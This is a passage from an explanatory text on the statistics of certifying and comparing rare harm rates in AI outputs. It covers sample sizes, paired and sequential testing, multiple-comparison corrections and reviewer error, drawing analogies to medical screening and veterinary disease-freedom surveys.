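That result depends heavily on the prior. With the old agent, there would be no reactions among 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the data are weak evidence that the new agent is safer. The prior already gave that conclusion a probability of about 89% before anyone had seen a patient. A developer eager to launch could reach a similar conclusion by choosing a favourable prior, so the rule of three is better for convincing outsiders. Priors are more useful when a developer has to make a decision and can defend the prior with data.

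Earlier test results are the most credible source, according to NIST. A developer who doesn't fully trust them can give them half weight, but this can make the conclusion less cautious. Suppose reviewers found two harmful outputs in 4,000 from an earlier version of a setting, then none in 3,000 from the new version. If the earlier sample counts in full, the 95% bound is about 0.68 in 1,000. If it counts for half, as one harmful output in 2,000, the bound falls to 0.60 in 1,000, because the only two harms found also count for half.

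Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero counts because of a case in which a cautious estimate of a test's error rate gave false comfort about a diagnosis. Casey, the newborn daughter of Winkler's co-author Smith, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that Casey had it depended on how often the test gave false positives, and so far it had given none. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows that the chance would be 100% if the false positive rate was zero, but only 4.9% if it was 1 in 13,000. With the rule of three's upper bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance was 1.8%. With an average based on expert advice and the test's record, about 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%. The "conservative" bound on the test's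 errors therefore made the disorder look about a third as likely as the best estimate did.

Developers can make a similar mistake when they choose between settings. Suppose setting A has a long record of causing harm in 1 in 1,000 outputs, while reviewers have read only 1,000 outputs from setting B and found no harm. B's upper bound is 3 in 1,000, so a developer who picked the setting with the lower bound would keep A. The average of the posterior is a better guide here. With the Beta(1, 1) prior, that average is about 1 in 1,000 for B as well, and any prior that reflects B's tighter limit would make it lower.

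### How much evidence a clean sample carries

Kaur measures what a clean sample adds to earlier beliefs without choosing a full prior. The method compares two candidate harm rates, a high one and an acceptable one, and asks how much more easily the acceptable rate would produce a clean sample. The answer is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − high rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

The new odds that the rate is high equal the earlier odds times this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the sample is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

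If we treat setting A's rate as the high one and setting B's as the acceptable one, a clean sample of 520 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is very little evidence. (AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.) A clean sample of 2,995 gives 0.22. If a developer thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, this larger sample would lower the chance that the setting has A's rate from 50% to about 18%. So a sample large enough to certify a limit of 1 in 1,000 can still leave a substantial chance that the harm rate is at that limit.

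The next table gives Kaur's sample sizes for four high rates, with the acceptable rate always half the high rate. Every sample has to be clean.

| What the clean sample should achieve | High rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the high rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance at the high rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
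| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each time harm becomes ten times rarer, the sample has to be about ten times larger. Kaur looked at eight public test sets with between 250 and 2,100 items. Several hundred clean results are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, even 2,100 clean results would cut the odds only to about a third, and a system with that rate would produce them 12% of the time. A system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce them 81% of the time. A developer with 2,100 clean results can still report an upper bound of about 1 in 700, and Kaur recommends this over saying only that no harmful outputs were observed.

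Which row a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If launching an unsafe setting would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates initially seemed equally likely, the odds of the unacceptable rate have to fall to a hundredth. For A and B that means 9,204 clean reviews. The number again depends heavily on the developer's earlier belief. A developer who already thought the acceptable rate nine times as likely would need only about 4,800.

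The formula also shows when one harmful output would tell the developer more than a clean sample. Finding exactly one in n multiplies the odds by nearly the clean-sample ratio times the high rate divided by the acceptable rate, which is 2 for A and B. In a sample of 520, one harmful output gives a ratio of 1.54 in favour of A's rate, which is stronger evidence than the 0.77 from a clean sample. With this factor of 2, the two results are equally informative when the high rate is about 0.69/n, or 1 in 750 for a sample of 520. One harmful output is more informative than a clean sample when the high rate is below that threshold, which for A and B means samples of fewer than about 690 reviews.

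Beyond about 1,390 reviews, finding exactly one harmful output is evidence for setting B's rate over A's, because A's rate would produce more on average. One harmful output in 2,995 reviews favours B's rate by about 2.2 to 1, yet the clean-sample plan would reject the setting. The plan that allows 12 harmful outputs can accept a setting on this kind of evidence. A fairly typical sample from B, with ten harmful outputs in 19,440 reviews, passes that plan and favours B's rate by about 16 to 1, compared with only 4.5 to 1 for a clean sample of 2,995.

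## How many judgments does it take to tell two settings apart?

Certifying setting B against a limit of 1 in 1,000, with a plan that passes it about 80% of the time, takes 19,440 judgments. Showing that B is safer than A takes about 47,000 judgments per setting, or 94,000 in all, even if reviewers never make a mistake.

### The formula for two rates

Suppose reviewers judge n outputs from each setting, and the true harm rates are p₁ and p₂. The observed difference between the rates varies from one study to the next, with a standard error of

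√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

At the two-sided 5% level, the observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

n per setting = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

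where z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, apply this formula to rates of 50% and 65%, which takes 167 people per group. When harm is rare, 1 − p is almost 1 and the formula becomes

n per setting ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For A and B, this is 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.0005², or about 47,000 judgments per setting. If both rates were ten times lower, the sum in the numerator would shrink tenfold but the squared difference would shrink a hundredfold, so the comparison would take about 470,000.

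Comparing average quality takes far fewer judgments. Stiennon and colleagues reported that people preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and another's 43% of the time. About 120 judgments per model can separate those two rates because they differ by 18 percentage points, whereas A and B differ by 0.05 points. Naqvi and colleagues list planning around the relative difference as a common mistake, and a developer who thinks only of "half as much harm" could easily make it.

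The usual 80% power is a convention from behavioural research. According to Naqvi and colleagues, it treats a false positive as about four times as serious as a missed effect. In a safety comparison, a missed effect may be the more serious error. A developer who wrongly concludes that B is safer gives up a little helpfulness, but one who misses a real difference may keep A and cause 500 more harmful outputs per million. Raising the power to 90% takes about 63,000 judgments per setting, and raising it to 95% takes about 78,000.

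### How many harms the study has to find

Multiplying the number of judgments per setting by the sum of the two harm rates gives the number of harmful outputs that the study should find in both samples together:

total harms ≈ 7.85 × ((r + 1) / (r − 1))²

where r is the ratio of the two harm rates. The rates themselves have dropped out. A twofold gap takes about 70 harms whether harm occurs in 1 output in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and rarer harm only makes those 70 take longer to find.

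| Harm rates per million outputs | Ratio | Harms needed in all | Judgments per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 100 | 10 | 12 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 and 250 | 4 | 22 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 and 500 (A and B) | 2 | 71 | 47,000 |
| 100 and 50 | 2 | 71 | 470,000 |
| 600 and 400 | 1.5 | 196 | 196,000 |
| 1,000 and 800 | 1.25 | 636 | 353,000 |

Halving a quantilizer's q at most doubles its harm rate, so two quantilizers whose q differs by a factor of two can never produce the differences in harm rate shown in the first two rows, although two KL coefficients could.

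*A prospective randomised cross-over study of the effect of insulin analogues* uses the same reasoning to plan a comparison of how often patients with diabetes have dangerously low blood sugar on two kinds of insulin. If the treatments are equally risky, each episode is like a coin toss, as likely to occur under one as under the other, so the calculation gives the total number of episodes the trial needs. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* similarly attributes most of the information about a screening test's benefit to the number of events, because the two groups are the same size.

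If reviewers read equal numbers of outputs from A and B, and the two settings are equally harmful, each harm they find is equally likely to come from either. If A causes twice as much harm, about two-thirds of the harms come from A. Among 70 harms, the split must be at least 44 to 26 to be significant at the 5% level.

A study needs at least six harms to reach significance on this test. If the two settings are equally harmful, the chance that five harms all come from the same setting is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. With six harms, it is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Finding six harms would take about 4,000 judgments per setting, and the chance that all six would come from A is only 9%. A sample of 2,995 judgments with no harms is large enough to certify a limit of 1 in 1,000, but two samples of that size, one for each setting, have only about a 2% chance of showing a significant difference between A and B.

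When a small study finds a significant difference, it exaggerates the size of that difference. Naqvi and colleagues warn of this for underpowered studies in general, and studies of rare harms are an extreme case. With nine harms across the two settings, only a split of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 is significant, so a developer who got a significant result would see at least an eightfold gap when the true gap is twofold.

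Advice differs on how to choose the gap to plan for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests estimating the required sample from a pilot study and adding a margin. Naqvi and colleagues would use a pilot to estimate variability but not the size of the effect. Their caution is clearly right for rare harms, since a pilot of 1,000 outputs from each setting would show B as more harmful 18% of the time. A developer who is unsure of the harm rates can instead fix the number of harms in advance. Reviewers then read equal numbers of outputs from A and B until they have found 71 harms in total. This does not bias the test, because the decision to stop depends only on the total, not on how many harms came from each setting.

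### Safety test suites as comparisons

Public test suites are much too small to detect differences like this. Kaur estimated how often each of the eight suites mentioned earlier would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A halving is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 studies, drawing a random number of harmful answers for each of two models and applying a one-sided test at the 5% level.

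Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. A suite would need about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. A two-sided test would, by the formula above, reduce the power of the eight suites to between about 10% and 47%.

Even these figures overstate how well the smallest suites can tell the two models apart. On 250 prompts, the models would give 2.5 and 1.25 harmful answers on average. Kaur's test uses an approximation that works poorly for such small counts. An exact two-sided test, which needs at least six harmful answers to reach significance, would detect the difference less than 2% of the time.

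Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the results reflect only the suites' sizes. But the suites measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The simulations also treat prompts as independent, although many suites contain variations on the same request. Kaur accepts that the exact percentages depend on the assumed rates, for which there are few published estimates. For a common harm that falls from 8% to 4%, half of the suites have adequate power. Harms under A and B are ten times rarer than in Kaur's main case, and comparing the two settings would take a suite about 22 times as large as the largest of the eight.

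AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to certify that a model's rate of harmful answers is below 1% if every answer is harmless, but a test of that size would usually fail to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

### Giving both settings the same requests

So far A and B have answered different requests. In a paired design, the developer takes one random sample of requests, has both settings answer each request, and asks reviewers to judge both answers. Only one answer can go to a real user, so the developer has to generate the other separately.

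If both answers to a request are harmful, or neither is, the pair gives no information about which setting is worse. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, counts only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one answer is harmful. Each discordant pair is a coin toss if the settings are equally harmful, so the calculation is the same as before:

n pairs ≈ 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a is the share of requests where only A's answer is harmful, and b is the share where only B's is. The difference a − b equals the difference between the two harm rates. The sum a + b is smaller than the sum of the harm rates whenever both settings give harmful answers to some of the same requests, and this overlap is why pairing can reduce the number of judgments needed. The table shows three ways the same two harm rates could arise.

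| Where the harm comes from | Both answers harmful, per million requests | Only A's | Only B's | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chance on any request | about 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 47,000 |
| 1 request in 500 is risky; A answers half of these harmfully and B a quarter | 250 | 750 | 250 | 31,000 |
| Every request that B answers harmfully, A does too | 500 | 500 | 0 | 16,000 |

Each request takes two judgments, so the totals run from 94,000 down to about 32,000. At best, comparing A and B with pairing takes about a third as many judgments as without it. In general, pairing helps only if the two models tend to do poorly on the same questions, as Miller (2024) states in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

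Harm appears to be concentrated in certain requests. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three answers, and the failures came from a small set of prompts. But a model's answers to the same request also vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. The middle row of the table is therefore more plausible than the last one, though both results come from safety test prompts and ordinary traffic may differ.

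*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired comparison of this kind. It studied models that send each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and tested whether running fewer experts to save time makes a model answer more harmful requests. Each model answered the same 472 harmful requests with and without the change, and an automated judge labelled the answers. When the requests came with instructions not to refuse, the share of harmful answers from one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. A few hundred requests were enough because harmful answers were so common. The study also reran the unchanged models with the requests in a different order, and the harm rate moved by up to 2.75 percentage points between runs. The models always chose the most probable next word, but batched calculations on graphics processors are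 not exactly reproducible. McNemar's test allows for these chance flips, which go in both directions, but they add discordant pairs and so raise the number of requests needed.

Averaging several answers per request reduces chance flips. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest detectable difference between two typical models tested on separate samples of problems is about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, Wang found that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

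Averaging several answers per question helps when a computer marks them with almost no effort, as on HumanEval, but wastes effort when people judge them. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Asking ten times as many questions once each would take the same number of judgments and reduce it to 4.2 points. In the middle row of the table above, drawing ten answers per request would cut the number of requests from 31,000 to about 6,700 but raise the number of judgments per setting to 67,000. Reviewers should therefore judge only one answer per request for each setting, unless suitable requests are scarce. Miller also advises against making a model less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour that the developer is trying to measure.

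A developer comparing two quantilizers can sometimes save more by reusing one sample for both, since A's options are a subset of B's.

### Trying several settings

Developers often try more than two settings. Suppose a developer tests five against a limit of 1 in 1,000, and each passes only if its own sample of 2,995 shows no harm. If all five have a harm rate exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives an example in which 50 tests at the 1% level have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false claim.

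The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests. With five settings, each test gets 1% instead of 5%, and a clean sample needs 4,603 outputs instead of 2,995. The total rises from about 15,000 judgments to about 23,000. The correction works even when the samples are related, for example because all five settings were tested on the same requests.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method for choosing a setting. The developer lists the candidate settings and sets a limit on the harm rate. For each candidate, the developer starts by assuming that its harm rate exceeds the limit, then calculates a p-value, the chance that a setting at the limit would do at least as well in the sample. Settings pass if their p-values are small enough after a correction for testing several settings, such as Bonferroni's.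 With 95% confidence, every setting that passes meets the limit. The developer can then pick any of them, including the one that gave the most helpful answers in the same sample, without weakening the guarantee.

For rare harms, the number of reviews needed depends heavily on how the developer calculates the p-value. Farzaneh and Simeone introduce the method with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for losses between 0 and 1. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it requires about 1.5 million clean reviews. The exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, which they recommend as a refinement, requires 2,995. The bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues use gives the same answer as the exact calculation when the sample is clean.

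Because conservatism settings have a natural order, from tighter to looser, the developer can use a correction that needs fewer judgments, called fixed-sequence testing. The developer tests the tightest setting first at the full 5% level, moves to the next only if it passes, and stops at the first failure. The method can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This limit holds for any order chosen before seeing the data, but a bad order can end the search too soon. If the looser setting is the safer one, as in some of the rankings considered earlier, testing may stop before reaching it.

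Testing settings in a fixed order also doesn't help if good settings often fail by bad luck. Suppose a developer tests quantilizers with q = 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the last two being B and A, and their harm rates double at each step, from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,000. If every sample has to be free of harmful outputs, the chance of certifying B is 6%, because any earlier setting may produce one and stop the sequence. The Bonferroni version does slightly better, at 10%. If the developer instead samples 19,440 outputs per setting and allows up to 12 harms in each sample, fixed-sequence testing certifies B about 82% of the time and takes at most about 97,000 judgments. To do as well with Bonferroni, the developer would need about 31,800 outputs per setting, with up to 19 harms allowed, for a total of 159,000 judgments.

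Many developers skip all of this and pick the setting with the fewest harms in its sample. Suppose all five settings really cause harm in 1 output in 1,000, and reviewers read 3,000 outputs from each. Each sample contains three harms on average, but the lowest of the five counts averages only about 1.2, which makes that setting's harm rate look less than half as high as it is. This is called the winner's curse. The lowest count is partly luck, and the luck will not continue in use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that the winner's curse can change which system a developer would deploy. They tuned the prompts of eleven open models on a benchmark and compared the winner's score with its performance on questions not used to choose it. A developer who has chosen a single setting can correct for the curse by reviewing a fresh sample from it. With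 Learn then Test, the fresh sample isn't needed to show that the setting meets the limit, but the harm count from the first sample is still too optimistic as an estimate.

Comparing every pair of settings requires a larger correction, because five settings form ten pairs. At a significance threshold of 0.5% per pair, detecting a twofold gap takes about 80,000 judgments per setting instead of 47,000. People who rank models rarely make this correction. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. Potraghloo and colleagues corrected for their 21 main tests with Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni because it compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 21, the next with 5% divided by 20, and so on.

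### Reading the results as they arrive

A review of 94,000 outputs may take weeks, so a developer will want to stop early if the answer is already clear. But a developer who runs an ordinary 5% test every evening and stops at the first significant result will too often find a difference that isn't real. Even when two settings are equally harmful, the count for one will sometimes move ahead by chance, and frequent checks make it more likely that the developer will test at such a moment. The chance of a false positive is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 19% with ten, and it approaches certainty with unlimited checks. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that people routinely stop evaluations early because money runs out or a provider withdraws a model, and that ordinary tests are invalid if the decision to stop depended on the data.

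Clinical researchers handle this with group-sequential designs, which fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. In Pocock's version, every check uses the same threshold, which for five checks is about 1.6% instead of 5%. For A and B, this raises the maximum to about 58,000 judgments per setting, but the study often stops early and takes about 38,000 on average. The O'Brien–Fleming version uses a very strict threshold at first and one close to 5% at the end. It takes about as many judgments on average, but its maximum is 48,000, so it suits a developer with a tight budget.

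Extending a sample beyond its planned size also requires a correction. *Efficacy Evaluation of an Intradermally Delivered Enterotoxigenic Escherichia coli CF Antigen I* describes a vaccine trial that enrolled more volunteers after unexpectedly few people in the first group fell ill, and the researchers then had to apply Pocock's adjustment. A developer who finds fewer harms than planned will also be tempted to add more judgments.

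Anytime-valid tests let the developer check after every judgment and stop at any point. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a bettor who wagers against the claim of no difference. Here, the bettor starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes a third of the current total, at even odds, on the next harm coming from A. A harm from A multiplies the money by 4/3, and a harm from B multiplies it by 2/3. If the settings are equally harmful, the bettor breaks even on average, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. A second bettor does the same with B. The developer can declare a difference as soon as either reaches $40, and the total chance of a false positive is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. Statisticians call the bettor's running total an e-process. The general rule, given in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026),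 is to stop when the total reaches 1/α for an error rate of α.

A test that lets the developer look at the results at any time needs stronger evidence. The bettor on A needs 13 harms in a row from A to reach $40, while an ordinary test needs six. If A causes twice as much harm, the bettor reaches $40 after about 67 harms on average, or 45,000 judgments per setting, but one time in five it takes more than about 95 harms, or 63,000 judgments. For 80% power, the developer therefore has to plan for about a third more judgments than in a fixed study. But a study using the betting test can continue if the result is unclear, whereas a fixed study has to stop even if it narrowly misses significance.

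The same idea solves the problem of extending a certification review after finding a harmful output. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the developer hopes the true rate is half that. A bettor who bets on the lower rate gains about 0.05% with every harmless output and loses half the money with every harmful one. The developer can certify the setting when the total reaches $20. This takes 5,987 outputs if all are harmless, and about 1,386 more for each harm that reviewers find. Setting B passes after about 19,500 judgments on average, almost the same number as in the fixed plan that allows 12 harms. A setting with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 passes after about 7,000, and the developer does not have to guess in advance which case applies.

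Sequential testing is especially useful with several settings, because reviewers can stop judging each one once its result is clear. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes a version of Learn then Test that proceeds in rounds and drops poor settings early. In a simulation of model rankings in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), stopping each model once its result was clear reduced the number of judgments to 22% of the baseline, compared with 84% when all models had to stop at the same time.

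The savings shrink as the settings' harm rates get closer. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that similar models may need almost the full set of questions. If A and B are equally harmful, a valid test will almost never stop early, so the developer also has to set a limit on the number of judgments. If the test reaches that limit, the result to report is a range for the ratio of the two harm rates. After 94,000 judgments with 35 harms from each setting, the 95% range would still run from about 0.6 to 1.6.

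## How much do reviewers' mistakes add to the number needed?

Comparing A with B takes 47,000 judgments per setting if reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss one harmful output in five, it takes about 59,000. If they also mark 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, it takes about 1.05 million.

### Why false alarms cost more than misses

Reviewers flag some outputs because they are harmful and others by mistake. If p is the true harm rate, the share of outputs that they flag is

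flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, reviewers flag 1.079% of setting A's outputs and 1.040% of setting B's. A causes twice as much harm as B, but its flag rate is only 4% higher, because only about 7% of the flags on A are correct.

Subtracting one setting's flag rate from the other's cancels out the false alarms on average. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows, for a similar problem in drug discovery, that the remaining difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that factor is 0.79, so the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.05 percentage points to about 0.04. This shrinkage matters much less than the random variation that false alarms add. In 47,000 outputs from each setting, reviewers would correctly flag about 19 more from A than from B. They would also raise about 470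 false alarms on each setting, and the difference between those two counts typically varies by about 30 through chance.

The table gives the judgments needed per setting for several combinations of errors.

| Sensitivity | No false alarms | 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs flagged | 1 in 1,000 flagged | 1 in 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47,000 | 53,000 | 110,000 | 681,000 |
| 80% | 59,000 | 69,000 | 157,000 | 1,054,000 |
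| 50% | 94,000 | 119,000 | 346,000 | 2,683,000 |

A reviewer who catches every harmful output but flags 1% of harmless ones needs as many judgments as a reviewer who raises no false alarms but misses about 93% of harmful outputs. False alarms substantially increase the number of judgments needed once they are about as common as harmful outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in estimates of how much content on a platform breaks its rules. Misses bias the estimate by the same proportion however rare violations are, while the bias from false alarms grows as violations become rarer.

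The remedy that takes the least work is to check every flag again. Vets do this routinely when they look for a disease in a region where it is absent or rare. In a review of methods for showing that livestock are free from an infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that vets usually treat their surveillance as having perfect specificity, because they investigate each positive result until they confirm it or rule it out.

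Giving every flagged output a second check adds only about 1% to the number of judgments, because reviewers would flag about 1,250 outputs in total if they judged 59,000 from each setting. If the second check removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the correct flags, the study needs about 69,000 judgments per setting instead of 1.05 million. If it removes as many false alarms but wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real harms, the study needs about 77,000.

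### What misses do to a clean sample

Rechecking flags cannot recover the harms that reviewers missed, because nobody looks at those outputs again. If reviewers raise no false alarms, they flag each output with probability sensitivity × p, so the rule of three becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × sensitivity)

At a sensitivity of 80%, certifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,740 clean reviews instead of 2,995. If the developer ignored reviewers' misses and stopped at 2,995, a setting exactly at the limit would pass 9% of the time instead of 5%.

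A sensitivity of 80% may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers inserted errors into AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. At a sensitivity of 30%, the clean sample would have to contain about 10,000 outputs, and a developer who stopped at 2,995 would pass a setting at the limit 41% of the time.

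### Correcting the flag rate

If the developer knows how often reviewers err, it is tempting to correct for the errors afterwards. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, estimates the harm rate from the flag rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the flag-rate formula for p:

estimated harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

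For setting A, this gives (0.01079 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 1 in 1,000, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one changes the result a lot.

Chance variation in the flag rate is one source of error. In 10,000 outputs from A, reviewers would raise about 108 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. After the correction, the estimated harm rate has a standard error of 1.3 in 1,000, which is larger than the harm rate. With perfect reviewers it would be 0.3 in 1,000, so reviewers' mistakes multiply the number of outputs needed for a given precision by about 17. Reviewers would raise fewer than 100 flags about one time in five, which would make the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction, replaces negative estimates with zero. A harm rate of zero would look reassuring,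 but here it would only mean that the sample was too small.

The specificity is also an estimate. If the developer believes it is 99.1% when it is 99.0%, the estimated harm rate for A more than doubles, to 2.3 in 1,000. If the developer believes it is 98.9%, the estimate falls below zero. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would have to judge about 152,000 outputs known to be harmless.

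Few calibration sets are close to that size. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that were not similar, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 9%. A range that wide may be acceptable when measuring something common, but not when measuring a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

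*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a reviewer who does little better than guess. When harm is rare, the correction is unstable even for good reviewers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that no correction can recover the true rate from a flag rate of zero. If reviewers never raise false alarms, the formula estimates a harm rate of zero from a sample with no flags, whether they catch 90% of harms or 10%. The adjusted rule of three is more useful here because it gives a higher bound when reviewers miss more harms.

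A developer comparing two settings can test the difference between their flag rates without knowing the reviewers' false-alarm rate, as long as that rate is the same for both settings.

### Proving freedom from disease

Vets and public health officials have dealt with the same problem for decades, because they often have to show that a region is free from an infection. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions with disease surveys* (Michael, Smith and colleagues, 2018) points out that an imperfect test produces some positive results even when no infection is present. Certainty would require testing every individual with a perfect test, so investigators instead choose a low rate, called the design prevalence, and test whether the infection could be present at that rate or above. The design prevalence plays the same role as the limit on the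 harm rate.

If investigators cannot recheck every positive result, they have to decide how many to allow. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes Cameron and Baldock's 1998 method, which uses herd size and the test's sensitivity and specificity to calculate a sample size and a cut-off. If the number of positive results is at or below the cut-off, the vet can be, for example, 95% confident that the infection is rarer than the design prevalence.

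*Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* (Handali and Pawitan, 2012) calculates such cut-offs for the pork tapeworm. One test detects antibodies to the adult worm in people, and the other detects antibodies to its larvae in pigs. The calculations assume 94% sensitivity for both tests, and specificity of 96% for the human test and 98% for the pig test. The cut-offs give 99% confidence that the infection rate is below 1%.

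| Number tested | Human test: positives allowed | Human test: chance that a disease-free region passes | Pig test: positives allowed | Pig test: chance that a disease-free region passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8.7% | 0 | 13.3% |
| 500 | 15 | 15.1% | 8 | 33.1% |
| 2,500 | 99 | 48.6% | 55 | 78.7% |
| 5,000 | 211 | 79.8% | 120 | 97.8% |
| 7,500 | 325 | 93.2% | 187 | 99.9% |

If officials tested 500 people, a region with no tapeworms would fail about 85% of the time. In 5,000 tests, a disease-free region produces an average of 200 positives, all of them false, and a region with a 1% infection rate produces an average of 245, true and false combined. The cut-off of 211 lies between these averages. To pass a disease-free region at least 80% of the time, officials need about 5,000 human tests but only about 2,575 pig tests, although both tests miss the same share of infections. With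 a perfect test, 459 negative results would be enough. Handali and Pawitan conclude that a more specific test (one with fewer false positives) is better for this purpose than a more sensitive one (one that misses fewer infections).

AI harms can be much rarer than 1%, and reviewers' mistakes then add even more to the number needed. Suppose a developer wants to certify setting B against a limit of 1 in 1,000 using reviewers with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and does not recheck their flags. A plan that passes B about 80% of the time needs about 418,000 judgments and allows up to 4,400 flags. With perfect reviewers, the developer would need 19,440.

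The larger plan also depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely, because B would produce about 4,345 flags on average and a setting exactly at the limit about 4,510. If the rate were 0.97% instead of 1%, a setting at the limit would pass more than half the time instead of 5%. Handali and Pawitan warn of the same mistake in disease testing, where officials who underestimate the specificity set the cut-off too high and may declare an infected region free of disease.

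Choosing the design prevalence is a separate problem. Michael and colleagues used transmission models to estimate how rare two parasitic worm infections must become in particular villages in Uganda and Nigeria before they die out. The thresholds varied by village and were often well below the World Health Organization's target of 1%. Harm from an AI system has no such threshold, so the developer has to decide how much is acceptable.

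### People miss more when targets are rare

The reviewers' sensitivity, treated so far as a fixed number, tends in practice to fall as harm becomes rarer. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

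Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which Evans and colleagues had specialists read the same mammograms in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the images were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common.

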